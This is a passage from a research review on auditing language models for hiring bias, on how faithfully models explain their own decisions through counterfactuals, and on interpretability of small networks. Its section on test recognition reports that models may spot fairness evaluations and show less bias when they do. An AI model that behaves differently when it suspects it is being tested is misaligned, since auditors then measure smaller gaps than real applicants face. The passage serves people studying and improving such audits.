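Names can suggest more than race and sex. Vohra and Ravikiran note that they also suggest social class and that people rate some as more foreign than others. First names can suggest age too, because they go in and out of fashion. If a model prefers Emily to Lakisha, the test shows that the name matters but not which of these associations is responsible. Gao and colleagues keep the stated age the same within each pair, which should limit the effect of age associations. Class is harder to control for because few CVs state it. An auditor could use several names for each combination of race and class and check whether the gap in the model's decisions follows race or class.

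The success of the internal edit doesn't prove that race explains the university results. Karvonen and Marks argue that it supports this explanation, because they derived the direction used in the edit from separate text about race. But if names signalled race in some of that text, the direction may also represent class, which names can signal too.

An edit can also make the text odd. Arcuschin and colleagues' program changed Neil to "Neila" and gave a Hindu affiliation to an applicant called Miguel Garcia. A model might react to the oddness instead of the religion. Their filter removed 42% of the proposed details for changing too much, which suggests how often automatic edits go wrong. They concede that some bad edits probably got through.

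Even a careful audit can mislead if the applications it compares differ in quality. When Vohra and Ravikiran reworded their instructions to models, one version seemed to lower Black-named candidates' scores by 0.32 points on a five-point scale. They found that their schedule had paired Black names with weaker applications. After they corrected for this, the wording changed the racial gap by 0.01 points.

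Showing a model several candidates together can also distort an audit's results. Vohra and Ravikiran found that the first candidate on a list had an advantage at least as large as any effect of race or sex they measured, though the comparison was too imprecise to say that it was larger. In *Beyond the Name*, forcing models to choose between two CVs made one group appear to succeed 39% as often as another, because of the format and the order of the candidates. Auditors can avoid these distortions by showing one CV at a time, or by putting each group in each position equally often.

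### Models released in 2026

Gao and colleagues tested 14 models, including four from 2026. Three of these four favoured Black-named candidates: GLM-5.1 by 1.60 points, Qwen3.5-397B by 1.04 and Gemma-4-31B by 0.67. The fourth, GPT-5.4-mini, had no significant gap for race or sex. The oldest model, GPT-3.5-turbo from 2023, favoured White-named candidates by 2.12 points, slightly more than the 1.6 points in a large field experiment on American employers. Gao and colleagues describe this as a reversal between generations of models, but only one of their models comes from before 2024.

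Other evidence on gender mostly agrees. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) cites a test of 22 models across 70 professions in which nearly all the models favored women. It also cites a contrary result and suggests that the direction of the bias may depend on the wording of the task and the job advertisement.

Vohra and Ravikiran tested five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, on hiring, lending and medical triage. After correcting for multiple comparisons, they found no significant effect of race or sex in any of their 36 planned comparisons. In yes-or-no hiring decisions, the gap was 0.2 points in favour of White names, with an interval from 0.5 in favour of White names to 0.2 in favour of Black names.

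These results don't show that the problem Karvonen and Marks found has gone away. Vohra and Ravikiran used minimal prompts, and Gao and colleagues gave only basic facts about each job, such as the employer, title and location. Karvonen and Marks also found small gaps in tests with little detail, and large ones only after they added more. The newer models did reject many candidates, shortlisting 56% in Vohra and Ravikiran's hiring test, but that test used only 12 CVs, and perhaps few of them were borderline. The obvious next step would be to repeat the Meta test on these models.

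### When the model recognises a test

A model may also behave better because a prompt looks like a test. Its training text may include published fairness tests, and *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task* (2025) suggests that training could teach a model to give approved answers to prompts in that format.

*Value Leakage* (2026) found that, on a task about donations, adding a note that the prompt was part of an evaluation greatly reduced the measured bias in almost all the models tested. If a model recognizes an unannounced hiring test just as clearly, the auditor will measure a smaller gap than real applicants face.

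Models can recognise some hiring tests as tests. Vohra and Ravikiran showed models four identical applications under names associated with different races and later asked what the request had been for. The models ranked the four candidates equal every time, and in 89% of cases they described the request as a test of fairness or bias. They did the same when the applications differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood, so the equal rankings don't show that they were hiding a preference. Because identical applications deserve equal ranks, this format can't reveal whether the models have a preference.

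Single CVs are less conspicuous as tests. No model described one as a fairness test when asked an open question. When a multiple-choice question included that option, models picked it for 70% of the lists that hid a racial comparison among varied applications. They also picked it for 74% of similar lists with no racial comparison, so the option itself seems to have prompted the answer.

A model may process a test differently from an ordinary prompt even if it doesn't mention being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that in all six models it examined, a simple program reading the activations could tell test prompts from ordinary ones better than chance. Employers can get around this in a way outside auditors usually can't. They can take applications they have already received, change one detail, and run both versions through their everyday screening prompt, one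 at a time and mixed in with other applications.

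## Language models explaining themselves

The auditors of hiring models edited CVs and compared the decisions. Chatbot users have an easier option: they can ask the chatbot what would have changed its answer. Suppose a model predicts that a 60-year-old man with a systolic blood pressure of 135 is at high risk of heart disease. His doctor asks what would have changed the prediction, and the model replies that it would have predicted a low risk at 110. This reply is a self-generated counterfactual, which is a counterfactual that a language model writes to explain its own answer.

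The search that Wachter and colleagues proposed runs candidates through the model to see whether they change its prediction. A language model just writes an answer, so although the reply looks like the result of such a search, nothing guarantees that 110 would change the prediction. The doctor can check by entering the same patient with the lower reading in a new conversation, since in the old one the model's first answer could influence its second.

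### Tables small enough to try everything

Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, tested whether the counterfactuals that language models give to explain their own decisions are valid and minimal. Nobody can prove minimality for ordinary text, because there are too many closer inputs to rule out, so the researchers created three small data sets and ran every combination of values.

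| Question to the model | Features | Combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Does this person earn over $50,000? | age, education | 1,920 |
| Is this house worth over $1.5 million? | area, bedrooms, bathrooms, floors | 1,600 |
| Does this patient have heart disease? | age, sex, blood pressure, cholesterol | 1,936 |

Mayne and colleagues used a template to turn each combination into a short English description, and the model answered the question for each one. With all the answers, they knew the true nearest counterfactual for every case. The model didn't have to be right about real incomes or house prices, because they compared it only with its own answers.

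They then asked the model to revise each case so that its answer would have been the other one. One version of the prompt left the size of the change open. Another asked for the smallest change that would work and explained how to measure it, using Gower's distance:

d(x, x′) = (1/p) Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / rangeₖ

Here p is the number of features, and rangeₖ is the gap between the highest and lowest values of feature k. The distance is 0 for identical cases and 1 for opposite corners of the data. If x* is the true nearest counterfactual, then

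excess distance = d(x, x′) − d(x, x*)

This measures how far the model overshot, and only valid counterfactuals count towards the average.

Suppose a model values a house with 2,000 square feet, two bedrooms, two bathrooms and one floor at under $1.5 million. The nearest house it values above that price is identical except that it has 5,000 square feet. Areas in the data run from 500 to 10,000 square feet, so the distance to this nearest counterfactual is (3,000/9,500)/4 ≈ 0.08. If the model instead answers with a house that has 10,000 square feet, five bedrooms, four bathrooms and four floors, the distance is 0.81 and the excess distance is 0.74.

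### Too far or not far enough

Mayne and colleagues tested seven models: Gemma 2 27B, Llama 3.3 70B, two versions of DeepSeek-R1, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1 and o3. The validity figures below are averages over all seven.

| Data | Valid, any change | Valid, smallest change | o3's excess, any change | o3's excess, smallest change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 97% | 36% | 0.16 | 0.02 |
| House prices | 96% | 20% | 0.42 | 0.01 |
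| Heart disease | 98% | 27% | 0.50 | 0.02 |

The models nearly always flipped their own answers when they could make any change, but they changed much more than necessary. When they had to find the smallest change, they usually changed too little to flip the answer. They found the exact nearest counterfactual in 2.9% of cases with the first prompt and 14.9% with the second, and no model exceeded 32% on any data set.

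The last column makes o3 look more precise than it was. A small change alters the decision mainly when the case was already close to the boundary, and the column leaves out the small changes that failed. A program that always moved one feature by one step, with no information about the model, would also find some nearest counterfactuals. Mayne and colleagues don't report how many it would find, so easy cases may account for much of the 14.9%.

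### The largest house in the data

When o3 had to turn a cheaper house into one worth over $1.5 million, it returned the largest possible house in 46% of cases, with every feature at its maximum. This counterfactual is valid but reveals almost nothing about o3, because anyone who knows that bigger houses cost more could have written it without using the model. It would also be true of any model that values at least one house above $1.5 million and never lowers its valuation when a house gets bigger, including one that uses only area or only the number of bedrooms.

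A user can still make use of such an answer by reducing the changes it proposes. In the example of the 2,000-square-foot house, she could reset the bedrooms to two and ask again in a new conversation. If the answer is still "above", the extra bedrooms weren't needed. Four such runs would show that only the area matters in this case, and about four more would find the cutoff by repeatedly halving the gap between 2,000 and 10,000 square feet. When several features matter, the result might not be the nearest counterfactual, but it would be much closer than the largest house.

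The failures under the other prompt are more dangerous, because an invalid counterfactual is false. If the doctor's patient lowers his blood pressure to the figure the model gave, the model may still classify him as high-risk.

### Why the models fail

Counterfactuals may fail because a language model's answers change with the wording of the question, leaving no fixed boundary to find. To test this, Mayne and colleagues put the income question to Llama 3.3 70B in 50 wordings. Its answers changed only in a narrow band of cases, and 91.4% of its failed counterfactuals failed under all 50 wordings. This rules out unstable answers as the main cause for that model on that data set. They did not repeat the check on the others.

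Trouble calculating distance may also have held back the four models not trained for long reasoning, but it can't explain o3's failures. Given a house and four alternatives, o3 picked the closest alternative in all 1,000 trials, and the two DeepSeek models did so in about 99%. The four models not trained for long reasoning did so in only 58% to 72%.

That leaves self-prediction, the ability to predict one's own answer to a different input. Mayne and colleagues read 30 samples of the reasoning that the larger DeepSeek model wrote about the houses and found no attempt to predict its own answer. The model used general knowledge, such as that more bathrooms usually mean a higher price, and often wrote as if some other model were doing the valuing. They then had it follow a six-step procedure that included proposing a change, predicting its own answer, adjusting the change and repeating this for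 at least five candidates. Validity rose only from 21.4% to 23.3%, and the excess distance grew from 0.025 to 0.033. The model now predicted its own answers, but its predictions were often wrong.

Mayne and colleagues leave open whether this is a fundamental limit of language models. They point out that ordinary training never rewards a model for predicting what it would answer in a separate conversation, so nothing in that training pushes it to learn this. They also expect worse results on real data, which have many more than four features.

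### Film reviews

*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, September 2026) seems more encouraging. Ten open-weight (publicly downloadable) models classified film reviews as positive or negative and judged whether one statement follows from another. They then had to edit each text as little as possible so that their own answer would change. The table shows how often the edit worked with the simplest prompt.

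| Model | Film reviews | Inference |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 1B | 3% | 22% |
| Llama 3, 70B | 82% | 87% |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5B | 17% | 53% |
| Qwen 2.5, 32B | 92% | 95% |
| Qwen 2.5, 72B | 94% | 94% |

The B in a model's name stands for billions of weights. Across all the models and prompts, each doubling in size went with a rise of about 12 percentage points. The gain appears to level off at the largest sizes, since the 72B Qwen model did barely better than the 32B one.

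Kalyvas and colleagues call this success rate faithfulness, but it measures only validity. They measured how much of the original text survived, but not how far each edit was from the smallest one that would have worked. In an example from their prompts, "The movie was dull, predictable, and failed to engage the audience" becomes "The movie was engaging, enjoyable, and pleasantly surprising." This edit flips the answer, but it replaces every criticism, so it doesn't show whether changing "dull" alone would have been enough. The high success rates therefore don't contradict what Mayne and colleagues found.

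The task also requires less self-knowledge than the house-price task. Almost any competent reader would call the second review positive, so a model can succeed by writing a text that everyone would classify the same way. A useful control would be to have a different model write the edits. If its edits flipped the first model's answers just as often, the success would come from knowledge of film reviews.

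Kalyvas and colleagues also asked the models to first name the words behind their answer and then edit those words. This usually produced smaller edits that matched more of the evidence human annotators had marked, but the edits did not flip the answer more consistently.

### Predicting a model from its explanations

An explanation can be useful even if it doesn't locate the boundary. In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) proposed judging explanations by counterfactual simulatability, which is whether they help someone predict the model's answers to related inputs. Suppose a model answers that eagles can fly, with the explanation that "all birds can fly". A reader would expect it to answer that penguins can fly too. If it answers that they can't, the explanation has misled the reader, although both answers are correct. They found that explanations often led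 to wrong predictions, and that more plausible explanations didn't lead to better ones.

The strongest evidence in favour of self-explanations comes from a later study with the same lead author as the house-price experiment. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, had 18 models answer questions about real records, such as whether a patient has diabetes, and explain their answers in ordinary prose. Five other language models then predicted the answer to a similar record, which differed in at most two features, with and without the explanation. The score is the share of their errors that the explanation removed:

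gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

The gain is the increase in accuracy divided by the initial error rate, so a rise from 80% to 86% is a gain of 0.06/0.20, or 30%. Explanations from all 18 models improved accuracy, with gains from 11% to 37%. A 100% gain was impossible because the models sometimes gave different answers to the same question. For Qwen3-32B, the highest possible gain was about 78%, and its explanations produced a gain of 36%.

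The findings of the two studies led by Mayne are compatible, because an explanation that mentions a patient's age can help someone guess the model's answer for an older patient even if the model couldn't have identified the age at which its answer changes.

These are averages, and between 5% and 15% of explanations, depending on the model, led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should drive on and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to drive on, citing a principle of not taking active measures, but it swerved when the men and women changed places. Explanations of such moral dilemmas removed only 6% of the predictors' errors on average, compared with 43% for diabetes.

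People may benefit less than these results suggest. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) had 28 participants predict GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions. With explanations, the participants' accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, or about 15 more correct answers out of 700, which could easily be chance. Their confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. Language models doing the same task improved by about 15 to 30 percentage points, and their predictions matched the participants' only about 60% of the time, so they are a poor substitute for human readers.

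Participants did best when an explanation stated a rule they could apply directly to the new question. Details that sounded relevant misled some of them. One read that a mail carrier's job is less dangerous than certain others and concluded that the model would call police work dangerous. Participants in the SafeLimit experiment similarly preferred counterfactuals to causal explanations but did not predict significantly better with them.

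Open-ended tasks are harder still. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) gives the example of a news summary. A reader told that "the summary should include the key event" can infer that a summary of the Olympics will mention the opening ceremony, but not how it will be worded.

### Training for better explanations

If models explain themselves badly because no one has trained them to do it well, training should help, but correct explanations to train on are hard to find. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes fully faithful explanations as unavailable and instead constructs substitutes from the words that most influenced the model's answer.

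In *Self-CTRL*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026) reward a model when its descriptions of itself agree with its behaviour. They asked Llama-3.1-8B to state its rule for handling a type of request, such as requests for hate speech, and separately gave it requests of that type. Copies of the model scored whether each response followed the stated rule. Training then changed the stated rules to fit the responses.

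Before training, an outside model read Llama's rules and wrote requests that Llama should refuse, and Llama refused 36% of them. After training, the outside model wrote new requests from the new rules, and Llama refused 92% of those while still answering nearly all the requests that its rules allowed. The new requests may have been easier to refuse, though. A second test is better evidence because it used the same 400 borderline requests before and after training. In that test, the gain in predicting Llama's refusals, on the scale described above, rose from −9% to 81%. The negative score before training means that the original rules slightly misled the predictor.

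Rewarding agreement can also teach a model to be vague. Pres and colleagues found that models tended to settle on rules such as "be safe", which fit almost any response. They countered this by asking for specific conditions and by using judges with opposing ethical views, who are more likely to disagree about a vague rule. Training can instead change the model's behaviour to fit the rules. This cut the success rate of harmful requests from 15% to 0.5%, but raised refusals of harmless ones from 1% to 10%.

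Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, trained models on counterfactuals directly. Their program finds odd behaviour in ordinary conversations, edits the prompt and measures whether the behaviour changes. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misread a short piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts. The code named two numbers "max" and "min", although "max" wasn't the highest value it could return. When the program renamed them "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake in only 1 of 30.

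Karvonen and colleagues turned thousands of such tests into yes-or-no questions of the form "if this were different, would your answer change?" They trained two open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-397B, on questions about their own behaviour. Both improved substantially, even on kinds of prompt they hadn't trained on, and did about as well as Claude Opus 4.8 when it read the same conversations. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that this ability isn't useful in itself, because anyone who can edit a prompt can run the test instead.

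Training the models to write their own explanations would be more useful, since an explanation could reveal a cause nobody had thought to test. The trained models' explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because they contained confident, specific counterfactuals that were often wrong.

None of these studies asked a frontier model released in 2026 to write counterfactuals for its own answers. The newest models asked to state their own nearest counterfactual were o3 and GPT-4.1, from April 2025, and the film-review study used models from 2024. The tests of ordinary explanations included models as recent as GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, from late 2025. Newer systems such as Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 were used only to predict other models' behaviour.

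### Does a model know more about itself than others do?

A model's explanation of itself would be especially valuable if it drew on information that outsiders lack. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne and colleagues tested this by replacing each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations produced a larger gain, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points depending on the model family. But for the GPT-5 models, the gain was 35.9% with their own explanations and 31.7% with the other model's, so an outsider could supply almost nine-tenths of the benefit, and an even larger share in the other families.

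Karvonen and colleagues found no such advantage. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on questions about themselves and about each other, and each model predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself. The two results may be compatible. In the first study, models explaining another model were given only one of its answers. In the second, they were trained on many examples of its behaviour, which could make up for a small lack of inside knowledge. The studies also used different models and tasks, so this explanation needs a direct test.

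Karvonen and colleagues gave Opus 4.8 three tools that turn a model's activations into readable descriptions, but none improved its predictions of how edits would affect behaviour, either. The descriptions usually mentioned both the detail that the edit would change and the behaviour being predicted. However, when the edit did change the behaviour, one tool's descriptions identified the detail as the cause in only 0.6% of cases.

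## Networks that learn modular addition

Language models are too large for anyone to trace most of their answers from start to finish, so researchers also study much smaller networks on tasks with known right answers. A favourite task is modular addition, adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by a fixed number. Hours on a clock work this way, with 12 as the fixed number, so three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock.

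Suppose a network adds two numbers from 0 to 6 and outputs the remainder after dividing the sum by 7. Given 3 and 5, which sum to 8, it outputs 1. A valid counterfactual is that it would have output 2 if the 5 had been a 6.

There are 49 possible pairs, and for each pair 42 others have a different answer, which makes 2,058 counterfactuals. A counterfactual depends only on the outputs for two inputs, so all networks that are right on every input share the same 2,058, as does a program that looks up each answer in a table of 49 entries. Counterfactuals therefore cannot be used to tell these systems apart. The original proposal has this limitation because it does not require an explanation to convey any internal logic.

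Internal measurements can reveal differences between networks that their outputs don't show. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) built two small networks of noisy units. One feeds its results back into itself and the other only passes them forwards, but both give the same outputs with the same probabilities at the moment the experimenter reads them, so no number of such trials can tell the networks apart. If the experimenter also records one internal unit, the odds reach 20 to 1 in favour of the right network after about 17 trials.

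### Clocks and pizzas

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained networks to add modulo 59, which gives 3,481 possible pairs of numbers. They compared two versions of a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models. One had ordinary attention, which controls how much each position in the input draws on the others. In the other, they fixed the attention to be the same for every input. Both learned to add perfectly, but Zhong and colleagues concluded that the two used different algorithms, which the researchers named the Clock and the Pizza.

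Both algorithms start by placing the numbers around a circle. With seven numbers, neighbours are about 51.4° apart, so 3 is at 154.3° and 5 is at 257.1°.

The Clock, which Nanda and colleagues had described earlier, adds the two angles. The total is 411.4°, which is one full turn plus 51.4°, the position of 1. A network stores positions as coordinates, not angles, so it has to multiply coordinates to add the angles, using the formula cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y.

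The Pizza finds the point midway between the two numbers. Pairs with the same answer have midpoints on the same line through the centre, as these four pairs show:

| Pair with answer 1 | Direction of midpoint | Distance from centre |
|---|---|---|
| (4, 4) | 205.7° | 1.00 |
| (3, 5) | 205.7° | 0.62 |
| (0, 1) | 25.7° | 0.90 |
| (2, 6) | 25.7° | 0.22 |

The two directions are exactly opposite, so all four midpoints lie on one line. The network only has to find the nearest line. The region nearest to each line is a pair of opposite wedges, like slices of a pizza. Finding the nearest line takes additions and absolute values but no multiplication, which suits a network without working attention.

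The network gives every possible answer c a score and picks the highest. If w is the angle between neighbouring numbers, the scores for the pair (a, b) are

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The Clock and the Pizza both score the right answer highest, but the Pizza's scores shrink when the two numbers are on nearly opposite sides of the circle. For (3, 5), the Pizza gives the right answer 0.62 and the runners-up 0.39. For (2, 6), it gives 0.22 and 0.14, which are close enough that a little noise could change which answer scores highest. The Clock gives 1 and 0.62 for both pairs.

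Networks make up for this weakness by using several circles, each with the numbers in a different order. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in their fixed-attention network, its accuracy fell to 32.8%. With three circles it was 91.4%.

These scores were part of their evidence for two algorithms. When they isolated a single circle in the fixed-attention network, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in its scores and the Clock formula for about 75%. In the network with ordinary attention, the score of the right answer depended much less on the distance between the two numbers, as the Clock formula implies. They also trained networks with intermediate amounts of attention and found a fairly sharp switch from one pattern to the other.

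These two algorithms don't cover every network that learned the task. Only 34% of the single-layer transformers that Zhong and colleagues trained in these experiments arranged the numbers in circles. Others used lines or more complicated curves, which they left for later study.

### One algorithm or two?

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the Clock and the Pizza both carry out a single, more abstract algorithm. This algorithm resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number by its remainders. For example, 10 is the only whole number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13.

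The theorem needs a modulus with suitable factors, which 59 lacks because it is prime. McCracken and colleagues propose that networks do something similar with groups of neighbouring candidates. In the example with seven numbers, the order around the first circle is 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6. Doubling every angle gives a second circle with the order 0, 4, 1, 5, 2, 6, 3. If the first circle narrows the answer to 0, 1 or 2, and the second narrows it to 4, 1 or 5, the answer must be 1.

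On this account, it doesn't matter whether a network finds each group by adding angles or by taking midpoints. McCracken and colleagues compare the two methods to different ways of programming the same standard search procedure. To support the theory, they replaced the activity of individual neurons with simple wave-shaped formulas, and networks trained under many settings kept their accuracy. The number of circles also grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus, as they had predicted.

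Zhong and colleagues could accept this much, because the networks would still be carrying out the one algorithm in two different ways. But in a later paper, *On the geometry and topology of representations*, several of the same researchers deny even that difference. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) downloaded a Clock network and a Pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had published. They examined all the neurons belonging to one circle together, just after the attention step, where the two algorithms should differ. A Clock should place every pair of numbers on the rim of a circle and a Pizza should spread the pairs over a disc, but both networks spread them over a disc.

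They explain this with a formula for what each neuron in that layer computes, which is approximately

cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + ψ)

Here φ and ψ shift the two waves. If the shifts are equal in every neuron, the neurons encode only the midpoint, which gives the disc. If the shifts are unrelated, the neurons encode both positions separately, which gives the surface of a doughnut. Neither case produces the Clock's rim. In hundreds of trained networks, the shifts were nearly equal, and their pattern was almost the same with ordinary attention as with fixed attention. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice".

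The downloaded networks are the strongest part of their case, because the original claim was based on these networks. But the differences in scores that Zhong and colleagues measured still need an explanation, and the two designs may use the disc differently in later steps. The claim that all networks share one algorithm also depends on how broadly that algorithm is defined. One of their designs did produce the doughnut, and they count this as the same algorithm because flattening the doughnut gives the disc.

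Other researchers haven't settled on one view. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) still describes the standard network as a Clock. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) credits Zhong and colleagues with showing that several algorithms exist for the task, and lists the 2025 work as unifying them.

These networks give the same answers, so even a complete set of counterfactuals would not settle this dispute or reveal that there is one. The scores give a hint, but the dispute is about what happens between input and output, which researchers can determine only by examining the networks' internals. Researchers can't ask these networks how they work, because the networks output only numbers. Language models can answer such a question, but their reports about themselves are unreliable.

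### What a valid counterfactual proves

A valid counterfactual can still refute some claims about a network. If the network for adding modulo 7 ignored the second number, it would give the same answer for (3, 5) and (3, 6). It answers 1 and 2, so the second number must affect something inside the network that in turn affects the output. One pair of runs proves this, provided that only the second number changes and the network always gives the same output for the same input.

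The proof applies only in that context. A badly trained network might add the second number when the first is 3 and repeat the first number otherwise. It would give the same two answers, even though the second number would usually not affect its answer.

A finite list of counterfactuals doesn't generally determine how the network behaves on other inputs. The answers for (3, 5) and (3, 6) would also fit a network that ignores the first number and subtracts 4 from the second. Each of the other 47 pairs has seven possible answers, so 7⁴⁷ functions, or about 5 × 10³⁹, fit these two results. A user could test all 49 pairs here, but no finite list covers every input when a feature such as income can take any value in a range. This is why a loan applicant can learn so little about a complex model from a single counterfactual.

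### When a change makes no difference

A feature can matter to a decision even when a counterfactual that changes only that feature leaves the decision the same. Suppose a lender refuses anyone who has a default on record or whose debts exceed half their income. An applicant with both problems would still be refused if only one were fixed.

| Default on record | High debts | Decision |
|---|---|---|
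| yes | yes | refuse |
| no | yes | refuse |
| yes | no | refuse |
| no | no | approve |

Her default and her high debts are each enough for this lender to refuse her, so removing only one doesn't change the decision. If she tests one change at a time, she might conclude that neither matters, when the decision depends only on those two factors.

Philosophers call such an outcome overdetermined, meaning that it has several causes, each sufficient on its own. In *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, Mueller (2024) argues that counterfactual tests systematically miss such causes. These tests count something as a cause only if the outcome would not have happened without it, and none of the causes here meets that condition.

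A failed counterfactual therefore shows only that this change makes no difference in this context. An auditor who wants to know whether a lender penalises defaults could test a thousand applicants with high debts and never see a decision change. She should test applicants with low debts, because a default could change the decision for them.

Removing both problems does get the applicant approved, but a lender that looked only at debts would approve her then too.

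### Activation patching

Researchers can also run counterfactual tests inside a network. In activation patching, they overwrite some of the network's activations during one run with activations saved from a run on a different input (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024, *How to use and interpret activation patching*).

*PatchLens* (2026) illustrates this with three runs of a language model. In the first, the model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and the researcher saves its activations. In the second, it completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The researcher then repeats the Colosseum run but replaces the activation at one layer and word position with the saved one. If the answer shifts towards "Paris", that activation was enough to produce the Eiffel Tower answer in the Colosseum prompt. Trying many layers and positions shows where the model carries the information that distinguishes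 the two prompts.

An ordinary counterfactual could show only that replacing one landmark with the other changes the answer. Patching also shows where in the network the difference takes effect, so researchers can use it to test claims about mechanisms.

Replacing activations can mislead in the same way as changing the input, though. Suppose a network adds modulo 7 with the two circles described earlier, the ordinary one and the one with doubled angles. It uses the Clock on both and adds their scores. A researcher runs it on (3, 5), which gives 1, and replaces the activations for one or both circles with those from another run.

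| Part replaced | From (3, 6), answer 2 | From (3, 2), answer 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary circle | stays 1 | becomes 5 |
| Doubled circle | becomes 2 | stays 1 |
| Both | becomes 2 | becomes 5 |

When the ordinary circle comes from (3, 6), it gives the new answer, 2, a score of 1, but it also gives 0.62 to the old answer, 1, because the two numbers are neighbours on that circle. They are far apart on the doubled circle, which gives the old answer a score of 1 and the new answer −0.22. The old answer therefore wins by 1.62 to 0.78. A researcher who used only (3, 6) might conclude that the ordinary circle does nothing, but when it comes from (3, 2), it determines the answer.

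*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) notes that in real networks, switching off a component may leave the model's behaviour unchanged because other pathways compensate. This is called the hydra effect. Such redundancy can hide a component that matters.

Mueller adds that effects inside a network don't necessarily chain together. He borrows an example in which a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks because of the boulder and survives because she ducked. But she didn't survive because of the boulder, since she would have been fine without it. Similarly, a researcher who shows that one neuron affects a second, and that the second affects the output, hasn't yet shown that the first affects the output.

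The results also depend on how researchers do the patching. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that different ways of altering the input and measuring the effect could lead to different conclusions. Similarly, *Certified Circuits* (2026) reports that replacing the test examples with equivalent ones can produce a substantially different circuit, the small part of a network that researchers identify as responsible for a behaviour.

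### Several explanations for one network

A more basic objection is that access to every activation may still not single out one explanation. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* on networks small enough to search almost exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network can build XOR from simpler steps in several ways. For example, it could check that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1, or it could check separately for "only the first" and "only the second".

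Méloux and colleagues used the two main strategies in the field. The first is to find a circuit that does the task by itself and then work out what its neurons compute. They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly, with an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each. The second is to start with an algorithm and look for neurons that match its steps under interventions like patching. They tried only two algorithms and found 159 perfect matches, including some for both.

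The problem grew with network size. With the circuit strategy, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, and no network had exactly one explanation. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, perhaps because it left less spare capacity. But a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones had 3,209 working circuits in its last few layers alone.

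These counts probably overstate the disagreement. Méloux and colleagues treat two explanations as incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different neurons. But if a network does the same calculation twice, both explanations are true. Running a circuit by itself is also a weak test, because it ignores what the rest of the network does. The 159 matches are stronger evidence of disagreement, since they passed a stricter test and included two different algorithms.

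Later work suggests that language models have the same problem, though perhaps less severely. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found several circuits for the same behaviour in models with up to 1.4 billion weights, and suggests that different circuits can amount to one mechanism. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), by contrast, found that its alternative circuits were not functionally interchangeable. According to *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026), alternatives are common when a model's confidence in its answer is low and less common when it is high.

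### Replies to the objection

Méloux and colleagues themselves discuss whether an explanation has to be unique. Physicists use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions. Likewise, an engineer who only wants to predict or control a network may be content with any explanation that works. That doesn't help someone who asks which algorithm a network really uses, as both sides do in the dispute about the Clock and the Pizza.

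Méloux and colleagues found that preferring the simplest explanation still left more than one candidate. They also doubt that an explanation should be rejected because it uses one more neuron than an entirely different one. They see more promise in requiring an explanation to cover all of the network's internal states and to justify leaving out any component.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends more varied interventions. Suppose two internal units implement the lender's rule, one signalling a default and the other high debts, and both are on for a certain applicant. A circuit containing only the default unit reproduces her refusal, and so does one containing only the debt unit. The circuits are equally simple, so the researcher can't choose between them on that basis. If the researcher switches the units on and off in all four combinations, only "refuse if either is on"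 fits the results. But a large network has too many combinations to try, and it may not be obvious which ones would separate the remaining explanations.

The paper takes its name from a 2009 experiment in which a standard analysis of brain scans found apparent responses to human emotions in a dead salmon. Some methods for explaining AI systems similarly find plausible mechanisms in networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. The paper therefore recommends running the same analysis on a randomised copy of the network. If the copy yields an equally good explanation, the original finding is worth little. Even if a finding passes this test, other explanations may also fit, so the paper advises researchers to report all of them instead of choosing one.

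Another option is to make a weaker claim. He and colleagues test statements such as "some group of at most two components carries this information", which stays true however many such groups exist. They confirmed 220 of 223 statements about circuits in language models with up to 7.6 billion weights, using interventions similar to patching.

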